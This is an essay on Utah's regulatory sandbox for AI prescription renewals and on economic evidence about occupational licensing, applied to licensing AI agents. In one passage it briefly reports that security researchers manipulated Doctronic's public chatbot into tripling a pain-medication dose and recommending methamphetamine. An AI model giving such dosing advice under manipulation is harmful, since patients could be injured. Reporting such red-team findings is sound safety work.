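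Published accounts of Nolla's stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each prescription for the first 100 patients, then daily reviews after the fact for 500 patients, then weekly reviews of a sample. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes two independent physicians in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third. It also requires an agreement rate of at least 95% and no missed "hard stops" across "hundreds of cases" before the second stage begins, which is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients.

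The 95% standard is lower than Legion's, even though Nolla's software has more to decide. The lower standard makes some sense because physicians choosing a first acne treatment have several reasonable options, and the wrong cream usually does little damage. But Nolla already reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, so if that figure is right, the company could pass without improving.

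Neither Legion nor Nolla is known to have moved past its first stage or published results from Utah. Nolla's pilot is due to end on October 5, 2027. Utah approved two more pilots around the same time as Nolla's. Vaidya (2026) called this "doubling down" in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans for women. Neither had started when ASCO AI in Oncology reported on them on October 8.

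### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked the office to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. All 11 were physicians or physician assistants. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a clinician needs to reassess the patient for each refill, because doses need adjusting, side effects appear and new drugs interact with old ones. Patients who keep refilling without this could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

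The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), by Division director Mark Steinagel and AI office director Zach Boyd, said the pilot was already operating at the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal before it went out. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state had adopted many of their suggestions. Steinagel and Boyd denied any financial interest. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and warned in a footnote that the state's open-meetings law allows such letters to come only out of public meetings.

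This was a good answer for phase one, when a physician still makes the decision, as the board wanted. It was weaker for phases two and three, when the state was relying on the software to do the reassessment and on physicians to find mistakes later, which is what the board objected to. The board's complaint about process was also sound, because Doctronic's proposal had presented the pilot as an opportunity for the board to learn and had promised to share performance results with it.

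Steinagel and Boyd invited the board to review data from the pilot and comment on future proposals. The board has since set up an AI working group, which now sees proposals before approval. The group's slides, in the State of Utah's *AI in Clinical Medicine*, list gaps the group sees in current regulation, including the lack of any framework for an AI system's competency, scope or oversight.

### What the office changed

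The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded some of the critics' points in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6. The memo mainly considers whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record before renewing a drug. Surescripts can show that a patient filled a prescription for the diabetes drug metformin, but not that the patient's kidneys have since deteriorated. The office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does.

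The office nevertheless rejected a firm requirement. Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their records or accept a free video appointment, but patients could decline both. The office pointed out that ordinary care often falls short of the ideal too. Covering physicians approve refill requests in batches with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people the pilot is most likely to help.

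These points are reasonable, but the office is less convincing when it plays down the value of health records on the grounds that the drug list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. In the same memo, it proposes requiring current laboratory results before Doctronic renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which were both on the list, and a blood test for patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone.

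The memo also called for removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills.

The state had promised patients that the agreement left their legal remedies intact, but Doctronic tried to take most of them away in its terms of service. The company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in the sandbox may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

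### Results so far

About three months after launch, the office posted an update on its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received two monthly reports, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When the software and the physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about convenience, 24-hour service and support for several languages.

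Boyd later presented the State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, to the medical board. According to the slides, which gave no figures, clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other, and the system generally erred on the side of caution. The office had started an independent evaluation, which matters because Doctronic had supplied the risk ratings for disagreements between clinicians and its own AI.

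The pilot has moved slowly. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported on November 4 that a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request. This may be because few patients used the service, or because the office was unwilling to approve the next phase. The original 12 months ended in October, so the state has presumably extended the agreement. The absence of serious incidents is encouraging, but a physician could stop every bad renewal during this period.

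### Does federal law allow it?

Utah can suspend only its own rules, and it is unresolved whether federal law treats software that authorizes prescriptions as a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) argues that such software meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. The FDA had not authorized any generative AI model when Bressman wrote in April. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Bressman replies that a bill pending in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with state approval, which suggests that current law is at least unsettled.

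The FDA has not intervened in Utah so far, and in July the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signaled it did not plan to. The agency could reverse that enforcement decision, which does not settle what the statute means. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same questions about Nolla in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, asking whether its system is a device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether software may prescribe acne drugs at all.

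Utah says its agreements cover only state law and do not interfere with the FDA's authority. Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs. If the FDA changed its position, the state's promise would not protect Doctronic.

Bressman, who co-wrote one of the proposals for licensing clinical AI, also objects to Utah's method. He says that under it "companies define their own benchmarks", persuade regulators to accept them, and study performance after deployment. He compares this to medicine before the Flexner Report and wants common national standards. The office answers that applicants may only propose benchmarks, which it and the regulating agency must approve. Bressman's description fits the original Doctronic agreement well, since the company's own proposal supplied the measures and the agreement set no pass mark, but it fits Legion's agreement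 less well.

### The draft bill

Licensing is one of four long-term models that Boyd asked the medical board to help evaluate. Under licensing, the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division would handle enforcement afterward. The other three were practice in collaboration with a physician, a framework based on clinical trials, and oversight throughout a system's life.

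On November 24, 2026, the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted a draft bill for the 2027 legislative session that would keep the sandbox instead. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft, called "Clinical Artificial Intelligence Governance". It divides AI systems into three classes:

- An assistive system may draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to act.
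- A directive system acts before any provider looks at the case, but only within a written protocol approved beforehand.
- An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, treatment decisions or prescriptions that no clinician meaningfully reviews. The draft defines meaningful review strictly enough to exclude checking a sample.

Doctronic's software would probably count as assistive in phase one and directive in phase two. By phase three, when physicians see only a sample of the prescriptions, it would look like an integrated autonomous system.

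Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a sandbox agreement. Utah currently limits these agreements to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions. Unless the legislature changes those limits, a company whose system performed perfectly for three years would have no permanent permission to apply for. The Cicero Institute's model bill, by contrast, lets a company move from a sandbox to a full license.

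The two bills also differ on liability. Cicero's would cap some damages for companies in the sandbox, while the Utah draft would forbid any agreement to waive malpractice liability. Under the draft, anyone who controls a directive or autonomous system, including its developer, could be sued for malpractice as a healthcare provider, and an injured patient could recover full damages from any one of them. A hospital that configures such a system might count as a controller too. The office describes the text as "not set in stone" and has asked for comments.

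## Does licensing make services safer?

Licensing has made at least one service safer. In the early twentieth century, new licensing laws for midwives reduced deaths in childbirth by 7–8%. Most studies of other occupations have found little or no improvement in quality. But those studies mostly looked at stricter requirements in occupations that states already licensed, and few could have detected rare, severe harm.

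### Why a minimum standard might help

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Owners of used cars know whether their cars are "lemons", but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell. The average car for sale gets worse and the price falls again, until there may be only lemons left. Professional services can have a worse version of this problem. A buyer soon finds out whether a car runs, but a patient may never learn whether a treatment was any good because, as the OECD points out, even the best doctors cannot treat every illness.

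Hayne Leland applied this reasoning to the professions in 1979. In Leland's model, a minimum standard can make society better off by removing the worst sellers, which lets the price rise enough to keep the good ones. The standard is most likely to help when customers care a lot about quality, get little value from poor service, and would buy almost as much at a higher price, and when good work costs little more to provide than bad work.

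Suppose 100 careful and 100 careless workers can each do one job, and plenty of customers will pay whatever an average job is worth to them. A careful job is worth $100 to the customer and costs the worker $70 in time and materials. A careless job is worth $20 and costs $10. If everyone worked, the average job would be worth $60, so careful workers would lose money and leave. The price would then fall to $20, and the 100 careless jobs would each create $10 of value beyond their cost, or $1,000 in total. If the state bans careless workers, the price rises to $100, the careful workers return, and their jobs create $30 each, or $3,000 in total. The ban is worthwhile if complying adds less than $20 to the cost of each careful job.

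If a careless job is worth $50 instead of $20, the average job is worth $75. That covers the careful workers' costs, so all 200 people work and create $7,000 of value. A ban would reduce that to $3,000, but careful workers would still favor it because their pay would rise from $75 to $100 a job. For this kind of reason, Leland concluded that a profession that sets its own standard will tend to set it too high.

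The example treats workers as careful or careless by nature, but in Carl Shapiro's 1986 model they can improve through training, which makes good work cheaper for them to provide. Customers cannot see how much training a worker has had, so workers have too little reason to pay for it. Licensing forces them to train, which benefits customers who want high quality. Customers who would have been content with a cheaper, more basic service have to pay for training they did not want.

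Good information about past work can reduce the need for licensing. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) note in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* that both Shapiro and Milton Friedman saw a well-functioning feedback system as an effective substitute for it. But feedback does less to protect third parties. The OECD gives the example of a patient who only wants relief from symptoms, when the public also needs a cure that stops the disease from spreading. That patient might leave a good review for a doctor who relieved the symptoms without curing the disease.

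### Midwives and maternal deaths

The strongest evidence that licensing can save lives comes from American midwifery, at a time when childbirth was very dangerous and midwives were mostly unregulated. Nearly all births took place at home, and a single midwife or doctor was responsible for the mother and baby. A licensing law is therefore easier to connect to a health outcome than in a modern hospital, where many licensed specialists treat the same patient.

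*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares the change in maternal deaths after states began licensing midwives with the change in states that had not yet done so. The data cover 1900 to 1940, when 22 states adopted licensing. The laws reduced maternal deaths by 7–8%, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 live births, when the average was 648. Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War, so if all of the benefit went to their patients, deaths among those patients fell by roughly 18%.

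The finding held up well to checks. Maternal deaths did not begin to fall before the laws took effect. Deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall when states passed the laws, although they should have if general improvements in hygiene explained the result. The estimated reduction was also larger in cities, where enforcement was stricter. The size of the effect is still fairly uncertain, with a plausible range of about 3% to 12%.

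Much of the benefit may have come from simple rules. In 8 of the 18 states with usable data, a midwife could qualify with basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and even these laws reduced deaths by about 5%. Requiring an examination made no measurable difference beyond that. Requiring graduation from a midwifery school may have helped more, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Many states expected midwives to be clean, several barred them from using forceps or giving drugs, and some told them to call a physician when labor became abnormal. The closest counterparts in Utah's AI pilots are the restricted drug lists and mandatory referrals to a physician. The academic proposals for AI licensing rely much more on examinations.

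The laws also came partly from a campaign by physicians, who blamed midwives for childbed fever, the infection that caused about half of maternal deaths. Doctors often carried the infection to mothers from other patients, and studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. So a profession may have selfish reasons for supporting a licensing law that saves lives.

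Kiser's study of midwives, which used birth records from 1989 to 2021, had a different result. When states began licensing midwives who are not nurses, home births increased by 20–30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or infants. Home births increased most among low-risk pregnancies, so the finding may not apply to riskier births. In this case, licensing gave patients more choice of provider, as a license for AI prescribing would.

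Other evidence from healthcare is weaker. Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Law and Kim (2005) that linked stricter physician licensing in the early twentieth century to fewer maternal deaths, but the study used only two years of maternal death data. They also cite Kleiner and Kudrle (2000), who examined the teeth of Air Force recruits and found no difference between those who grew up in states with strict dental licensing and those from states with looser rules.

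### Home repairs and Uber rides

Farronato and colleagues studied an online platform where people request quotes for jobs such as plumbing and painting. They scored the strictness of licensing rules across 44 states and 18 occupations, then compared outcomes for 923,735 requests. A typical increase in strictness was the difference between Oregon's rules for pest control, which require two exams and $206 in fees, and Rhode Island's rules for plumbers, which require two exams, $737 in fees and five years of experience.

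A step of that size reduced the number of quotes by about 2% and raised prices, but had no detectable effect on the share of customers who left a five-star review or on how many used the platform again. The estimate for reviews is precise enough to rule out an improvement of more than about one percentage point. But reviews may not reflect hidden dangers, because, as Farronato and colleagues point out, a customer may not learn that a roofer ignored basic safety measures until it is too late to leave a review.

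Customers also paid little attention to licenses. When the platform added a badge confirming a worker's license, the worker's chance of being hired did not change, whereas a first review raised it. In a separate survey, fewer than 1% of customers named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Some may have assumed that everyone was licensed. In the published version of the paper, Farronato and colleagues (2024) also report some evidence that customers treat licenses and reviews as substitutes.

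A study of Uber drivers measured safety more directly, using passenger ratings and electronic measurements of driving for individual trips. It compared licensed and unlicensed drivers around New York City and New Jersey, and in Houston before and after it relaxed its rules. Because Uber tends to send whichever driver is nearby, chance largely determined which kind of driver a passenger got. Licensing did not consistently improve service or safety, according to a summary on the *Research* page of CLEAR, an association of licensing regulators. In Houston, the ratings and driving of those who entered after deregulation were indistinguishable from those of drivers who already had licenses.

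Of these studies, the Uber study comes closest to what an operator could do with an AI agent's logs. It also shows that direct records of the work can make a license less informative. However, Uber already tracked its drivers and collected ratings, so the result may not apply to a taxi market without that information.

### Accountants and teachers

*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) studied a rule that raised the education requirement for certified public accountants from 120 college credit hours to 150, usually about an extra year. States adopted the rule at different times, beginning with Florida in 1983. The number of first-time candidates for the licensing exam fell by 15%. The decline included strong candidates, who would have passed every section, as well as weak ones.

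Barrios followed more than 23,000 accountants through their online résumés and found no significant difference between those who qualified under the new rule and those who did not in how quickly they won promotion, how long they stayed with a firm or whether they left public accounting. Careers are an indirect measure of audit quality, and people may leave embarrassing jobs off a résumé. But the same data showed that people with master's degrees were promoted faster, so the data were good enough to reveal some differences. One likely reason the rule did not improve careers is that candidates could meet it with courses outside accounting. According to Chicago Booth's *Have we been overtraining accountants*, at least half of the states have since created routes that require less education, with practical experience replacing some of the college credits.

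Stricter licensing requirements for teachers had a modest benefit. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, matched 37 kinds of state requirement from 1991 to 2007 to a survey of 26,280 teachers. They measured teachers' quality by the selectivity of their college. Making requirements one standard deviation stricter raised quality at the 10th percentile of secondary teachers by 0.14 standard deviations. It had no significant effect on the average or the best secondary teachers, and no detectable effect in elementary schools.

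This is how a minimum standard should work, but Larsen and colleagues also warn that extra requirements can drive away strong candidates, who have better-paid alternatives. The benefit came from requiring academic courses, while teacher tests and courses in teaching methods had no reliable effect. The study does not show that pupils learned more, because graduates of selective colleges are not always better teachers.

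### Electricians

*Life, limbs, and licensing* (Kleiner and Park, 2014) found that licensing electricians had no systematic effect on their injury rate, the severity of their injuries or their death rate. The study compared state and local licensing rules with government records of electricians' injuries and deaths from 1992 to 2007. Electrical work is physically dangerous, and electricians training for a license spend about 10% of their class time on health and safety, so one might have expected licensing to prevent injuries.

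The study has two important limits. It measured harm to electricians, but they are usually licensed to protect the people who live with the wiring. It also covered few introductions of licensing, since only Louisiana, Massachusetts and Tennessee went from no license to a state license during the study period, and Massachusetts did so in the final year. Most of the other changes replaced local licensing with state licensing or adjusted existing rules.

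Licensing can also affect safety by changing what customers do. Anderson and colleagues note that higher prices may push people toward cheaper, inferior alternatives. Homeowners who cannot afford a licensed electrician might do their own wiring, and that risk would not appear in statistics on electricians' injuries.

### Why the results differ

| Occupation | What the study compared | What it measured | Effect of licensing or stricter rules |
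|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives, 1900–1940 | No license and a first license | Maternal deaths | 7–8% fewer deaths |
| Home services | Looser and stricter rules | Reviews and repeat use | None detected |
| Uber drivers | Unlicensed and licensed drivers | Ratings and driving behavior | No consistent improvement |
| Accountants | 120 and 150 credit hours | Careers | None detected |
| Teachers | Looser and stricter rules | Selectivity of their colleges | Better secondary teachers at the bottom |
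| Electricians | Mostly changes in existing rules | Workers' injuries and deaths | None detected |

Part of the explanation is how bad the work was to begin with. In 1900, an untrained midwife could kill a patient by not washing her hands, and a little instruction could prevent that. An accountant with 120 credit hours already had a college education and had to pass a difficult exam, so another 30 hours could do less to improve the work. The OECD's review of the research likewise reports that the few studies of first-time licensing, including those of midwives and physicians, tend to find benefits.

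The danger of the work also matters, because a standard that prevents a few mistakes is worth more when a mistake can kill someone. The OECD cites a review by Kleiner (2017) that found little benefit from licensing seldom-licensed occupations such as interior design. Even in healthcare, where the work is more dangerous, few studies found a benefit, and those that did found a small one.

Reviews help explain the results for home repairs and Uber, because customers could use them to avoid workers with bad records, licensed or not. A woman choosing a midwife in 1910 had only her neighbors' experience, which was an unreliable guide. Childbirth was risky enough that a good midwife might lose a patient while a bad one, by chance, lost none.

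Rare harm is also hard to measure. A simple comparison would need about 450,000 births in each group to reliably detect the reduction in deaths that Anderson and colleagues found. They could detect it because they had four decades of death records from many states. Studies that use customer ratings can miss such harm almost entirely, and ratings remain a common source of data, including in *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (2026), which covers firms in 38 occupations.

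Some critics of licensing therefore go too far. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that existing evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. That is a fair summary of the research on accountants and home repairs, but the midwife study is strong evidence against it as a general rule, and the teacher study is some evidence too. The research gives much more reason to doubt an additional requirement in an established profession than a basic standard in dangerous, unregulated work.

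### Which conditions hold for AI agents?

Some AI agents do work dangerous enough for a licensing standard to matter. An agent that wrongly renews a prescription for a blood thinner, for example, can cause a fatal bleed. Evidence from home services suggests that licensing an agent that books plumbers would add cost without making customers happier.

Nobody knows how well unlicensed agents would prescribe, because the law mostly keeps them from doing it. Early reports from Utah suggest that Doctronic's system is much better than an untrained midwife was in 1900, but the state chose that company and physicians were checking its work. A license would also have to deal with the worst companies that might enter the market. Many companies could build on the same few models, so their quality might differ mainly because of their instructions, data and safeguards, which patients cannot see.

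Reviews would not help those patients much. A patient can judge whether an agent was quick and polite but usually not whether it should have asked for a kidney test. The developer may also have changed the agent since the reviews were written.

An operator can log every case an agent handles. Regulators of human professionals rely heavily on training and examinations, partly because they cannot watch people work. With an agent, they could examine the work itself, including every question it asked, answer it received and decision it made. Operators with poor results have little reason to publish them voluntarily. If all operators had to publish reliable results, hospitals and insurers could compare agents directly, and Akerlof's problem, that buyers cannot judge quality, would be less severe.

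Logs also record what the agent did, not what happened to the patient, and Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns about. Logging therefore does not yet ensure that anyone will measure rare, severe harm. A state could fix much of this by matching the logs to hospital and death records.

Showing that serious harm is rare would also take many cases. Legion Health's two closely reviewed stages in Utah cover 1,250 requests. Even if none of them led to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without serious harm. A company operating in several states could reach that number far faster than any individual physician, but a major change to the model might restart the count.

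However many cases a state had, it would need a comparison group to tell whether licensing itself had made patients safer. Anderson and colleagues had one because states licensed midwives at different times. The Cicero Institute's model bill would let a state restrict a new AI service to certain counties. If the state chose those counties at random, it could compare their hospital admissions and deaths with those in the rest of the state.

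## What does licensing cost, and who gains from it?

Licensing usually makes a service scarcer and more expensive. The people who most clearly gain are those already in the job when licensing begins, because they can often keep working without meeting the new requirements. In occupations that only some American states license, the costs appear to exceed the benefits. But that finding doesn't cover medicine, and much of the cost comes from the time people spend in training, which doesn't have to be repeated for each copy of an AI system.

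### Friedman's argument

In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman argued that licensing mainly serves the people who hold the licenses. Requests for licensing laws come from members of the occupation and rarely from customers who feel cheated, even though legislators say the laws protect the public. Barbers will go to the legislature to testify because their whole income depends on the rules for barbering, while their customers spend too little on haircuts to have a reason to go.

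Once a licensing law passes, members of the occupation tend to run the system. Friedman cited the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that 75% of licensing boards consisted entirely of license holders. Some requirements had nothing to do with competence. In 1952, for example, Texas began making would-be pharmacists swear they were not Communists. Friedman also explained that such laws last because people who fail to get a license find other work and stop caring about the rules.

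Friedman accepted one argument for licensing, that bad work can harm third parties. An incompetent physician, for example, might start an epidemic. Friedman saw much less reason to protect customers from their own poor choices, since they could use certificates to see who was qualified and still choose for themselves. Licensing also takes away the cheaper, more basic service that some people would have chosen, which Econlib's *Timmons on Occupational Licensing* calls the "Cadillac effect". This effect can be missed in studies of average quality, which leave out people who end up with no service.

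The historical record supports much of Friedman's argument that occupations push for their own licensing. Carollo and colleagues linked new laws to professional associations and competition from immigrants. They also found that regulation seems to have protected workers from that competition, because immigration increased the number of foreign-born workers in an occupation less once a state regulated it. But Friedman was wrong that the pressure "invariably" comes from the occupation. In later decades, party control and legislators' ideology became better predictors of when a state would act, which suggests that politicians started some of these laws themselves.

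### Measuring the cost

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated whether licensing leaves workers and customers better off overall. They used 2015 to 2018 survey data on more than 600,000 workers to measure the share who were licensed in each occupation in each state. They then compared that share with those for the same occupation in other states and for other occupations in the same state. Electricians, for example, need a state license in Arizona but not in New Mexico.

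"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that going from no licensing to full licensing raises hourly wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduces the number of workers by 29%. Licensing also delays young people's entry into the occupation by about 1.1 years.

Kleiner and Soltas infer who is better off from people's choices, because these figures do not show it directly. If higher wages more than made up for the cost of getting a license, more people would want to enter the occupation. Fewer do, so workers must be worse off on balance. For customers, Kleiner and Soltas look at total spending. When customers can switch fairly easily to other services, they spend more on an occupation's services if quality rises by more than price, and less if it doesn't. Spending appears to fall under licensing, though this part of the estimate is imprecise.

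Overall, licensing reduces an occupation's surplus, the total value that workers and customers get from trading its services, by about 12%. Workers bear about 70% of the loss and customers 30%. Higher wages cover only about 60% of what it costs workers to qualify. Customers value the licensed service more, but the added value offsets only 80% of the price increase.

Workers lose from licensing, but their own associations lobby for it because existing workers who are exempt from the new requirements get the higher wages without the burden of meeting them, which falls on later entrants.

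The 12% figure ranges from about 8% to 22% under other plausible assumptions about how readily workers change occupations and customers change services. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within the same state, the estimated fall in employment shrank to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant. However, *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2018) used differences in the law at state borders and found that licensing reduces labor supply by 17–27%, so a sizable reduction seems likely.

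Poorer customers may lose the most from licensing. The OECD describes a childcare study in which licensing reduced the number of providers in low-income neighborhoods and raised their quality in high-income ones, although the difference by income was estimated imprecisely.

### What the estimate leaves out

Kleiner and Soltas measure the benefit of licensing by what customers will pay for it. This misses benefits that customers cannot perceive. If a pregnant woman in 1910 did not know that licensed midwives were less likely to give her a fatal infection, she would not have paid more for one, and the lives saved would have counted as no benefit. The measure also leaves out benefits to third parties, such as the neighbors of a house with safe wiring.

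Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge both gaps. They calculate that benefits to third parties would have to be worth about 9% for each year of required training to reverse their result, which is more than the 6% that customers seem willing to pay. Kleiner and Soltas consider benefits that large implausible for the occupations they studied. Such benefits are more plausible in medicine, where mistakes can kill and patients often can't recognize them.

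The estimate does not cover medicine or law, because every state licenses physicians and lawyers, which leaves no unlicensed state for comparison. Customers valued licensing more in occupations that more states license. Kleiner and Soltas extend that pattern to occupations that all states license, extrapolating well beyond their data, and estimate that licensing raises willingness to pay there by about 50%, which would be enough to make it worthwhile.

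Medical licensing may still be stricter than necessary. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing US and International* (2026) reports that the number of physicians per person grew by 0.8% a year in the United States between 2000 and 2022, about half the average rate for OECD countries. This is consistent with a profession that limits its own numbers. But the supply of physicians also depends on the number of places in medical schools and residency programs, so the comparison cannot show how much licensing contributed.

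### Professions that want to keep AI out

Some physicians have asked for laws that would reserve work for physicians no matter how well an AI system performs. The AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), the resolution against independent licenses for AI, also sought model legislation to stop AI from being a "prescriptive or care management substitute for a physician". It cited Doctronic's pilot and the Cicero Institute's bill as background. The resolution made no exception for a system that proved safer than physicians, although a rule concerned only with safety would probably include one.

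Existing AMA policy, which the resolution reprints, calls for a "qualified human" to be able to intervene in clinical decisions that AI influences, and it defines that person as a licensed physician. Under that definition, a nurse practitioner in a state with full practice authority may renew a prescription alone but would not qualify to oversee software that does the same thing. The policy also states that medical specialty societies should set the standards for AI in their fields. Leland's model predicts that a profession with this power will tend to set the standard too high.

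The public record doesn't establish the AMA's motives for its positions. Physicians could lose income if cheap automated renewals replace some paid visits, but they also have real safety concerns. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. Utah's renewal system has some separate safeguards, so the same tricks might not work there.

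Groups without physicians' incomes to protect have raised similar objections. A letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards posted by the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that prescription renewals often require individual judgment about side effects, overdue tests and new medications. The AMA itself has not ruled out every kind of license. In June it resolved to study the licensing of autonomous AI, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026).

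### AI companies that might want costly licenses

An established AI company could benefit from a license that its smaller rivals cannot afford. Suppose complying with a license costs $500,000 a year regardless of a company's size. A company that handles a million renewals a year would pay 50 cents for each, while one that handles 10,000 would pay $50, more than 12 times Doctronic's $4 fee.

The best-known request for licensing by an AI company concerned developers rather than agents. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. Critics saw this as an attempt to shut out competitors, though Altman had said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies. Two years later, he warned senators against requiring government approval before a model's release. His statements show that a leading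 company once supported licensing, but not that it wanted to exclude rivals.

The Cicero bill partly fits Friedman's theory. No patients are known to have asked for it, and its damages cap and insurance rule would benefit the companies it licenses. But it would mainly let new competitors into a market that physicians now largely control. The bill's minimum bond of $50,000 would not stop a serious startup, although malpractice insurance might.

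Companies that win the first licenses may later ask legislators to make the requirements tougher. This is only a suspicion, though the history of other occupations makes it a reasonable one. States could reduce the temptation by basing fees on the number of patients a company serves. The federal office that Bergman and colleagues propose would depend on developers' fees, so it would have to decide immediately whether to set them this way.

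### When one license covers a million patients

The estimates for human workers don't carry over directly to AI. Most of the loss that Kleiner and Soltas found falls on workers, who each have to spend time qualifying. An AI company only has to qualify a system once and can then run many copies of it. The cost of licensing AI comes mainly from weaker competition and from services that patients never get.

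Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a region needs a million prescription renewals a year and each of its 1,000 clinicians can handle 1,000. If a licensing rule excludes 250 clinicians, the rest cannot meet the demand without working longer, and the price rises. Suppose instead that four AI companies could each handle all million renewals. If a rule excludes one of them, competition among the other three should keep the price low. If it excludes three, the remaining company can still serve everyone, but it could charge nearly as much as a clinician. A regulator would therefore need to worry less about total supply and more about whether several independent companies hold licenses.

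But the regulator's mistakes become much more expensive. Suppose each renewal is worth $30 more to the patient than the best alternative, and a serious injury costs $1 million.

| Illustrative figures for one year | One clinician | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Loss from refusing a safe applicant | $30,000 | $30 million |
| Net loss from approving an applicant who seriously injures an extra 1 in 10,000 patients | $70,000 | $70 million |

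The loss is $30 million only if no equally good system already has a license. If one does, patients can use it instead, so they lose little when regulators refuse a second system. The earliest decisions therefore matter most, and regulators will make them with the least evidence.

In this example, the AI system is worth licensing if it causes fewer than 30 extra serious injuries per million renewals. Showing that the rate is below that would take about 100,000 renewals without a serious injury, far more than the closely reviewed stages of Utah's pilots include.

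A limited license could reduce the cost of a mistake. If the regulator allowed only 100,000 renewals in the first year, approving the dangerous system would cost $7 million instead of $70 million. But if the system was safe, the limit would deprive patients of $27 million in benefits that year.

### Less restrictive options

Economists generally recommend the mildest rule that solves the problem. Friedman preferred certification to licensing because customers can still hire uncertified workers, which limits how much certified ones can charge. Certification works best when buyers understand the certificate and bear most of the risk themselves. The OECD points out that companies usually know more about the services they buy than individuals do. A certificate might therefore be enough for an agent that handles a company's invoices.

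Registration helps most after something has gone wrong. Friedman gave the example of numbered taxis, where a passenger can report a robbery by remembering the taxi's number. Similarly, an injured person could use a register of AI agents to find out which company to sue, but the register would not keep a bad agent off the market.

A bond is money, or a guarantee from another firm, that can pay for harm a company causes. Kleiner and Soltas note that trucking companies face bonding and insurance requirements because their accidents can injure other people. Bonding gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring a regulator to judge its competence. But it works only if victims can trace the harm to the company and the bond is large enough to cover it. In the example above, the Cicero bill's minimum bond would cover a twentieth of the cost of one injury, so the bill's separate insurance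 requirement matters.

The OECD describes another option called negative licensing, in which anyone may do the work until a regulator bars them. Australian authorities have suggested it for low-risk work such as hairdressing. It could suit agents that book travel, as long as the ban applied to the company and its owners, who could otherwise evade it by renaming the agent. A government can also require a license only for supervisors, but with AI, whether this works depends on whether supervisors catch mistakes.

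The case for a full license is strongest when bad work can cause serious harm and customers cannot judge its quality, which is why the OECD treats healthcare as a leading example. Even then, regulators should ask what causes the bad work. The OECD cites Australia's Productivity Commission, a government research body, which asks whether poor quality comes from a lack of training or from poor incentives. If a company lets its agent skip safety questions to save money, a harder examination won't help much, because the agent may already be able to identify the right questions. Making the company pay for injuries would address the cause more directly.

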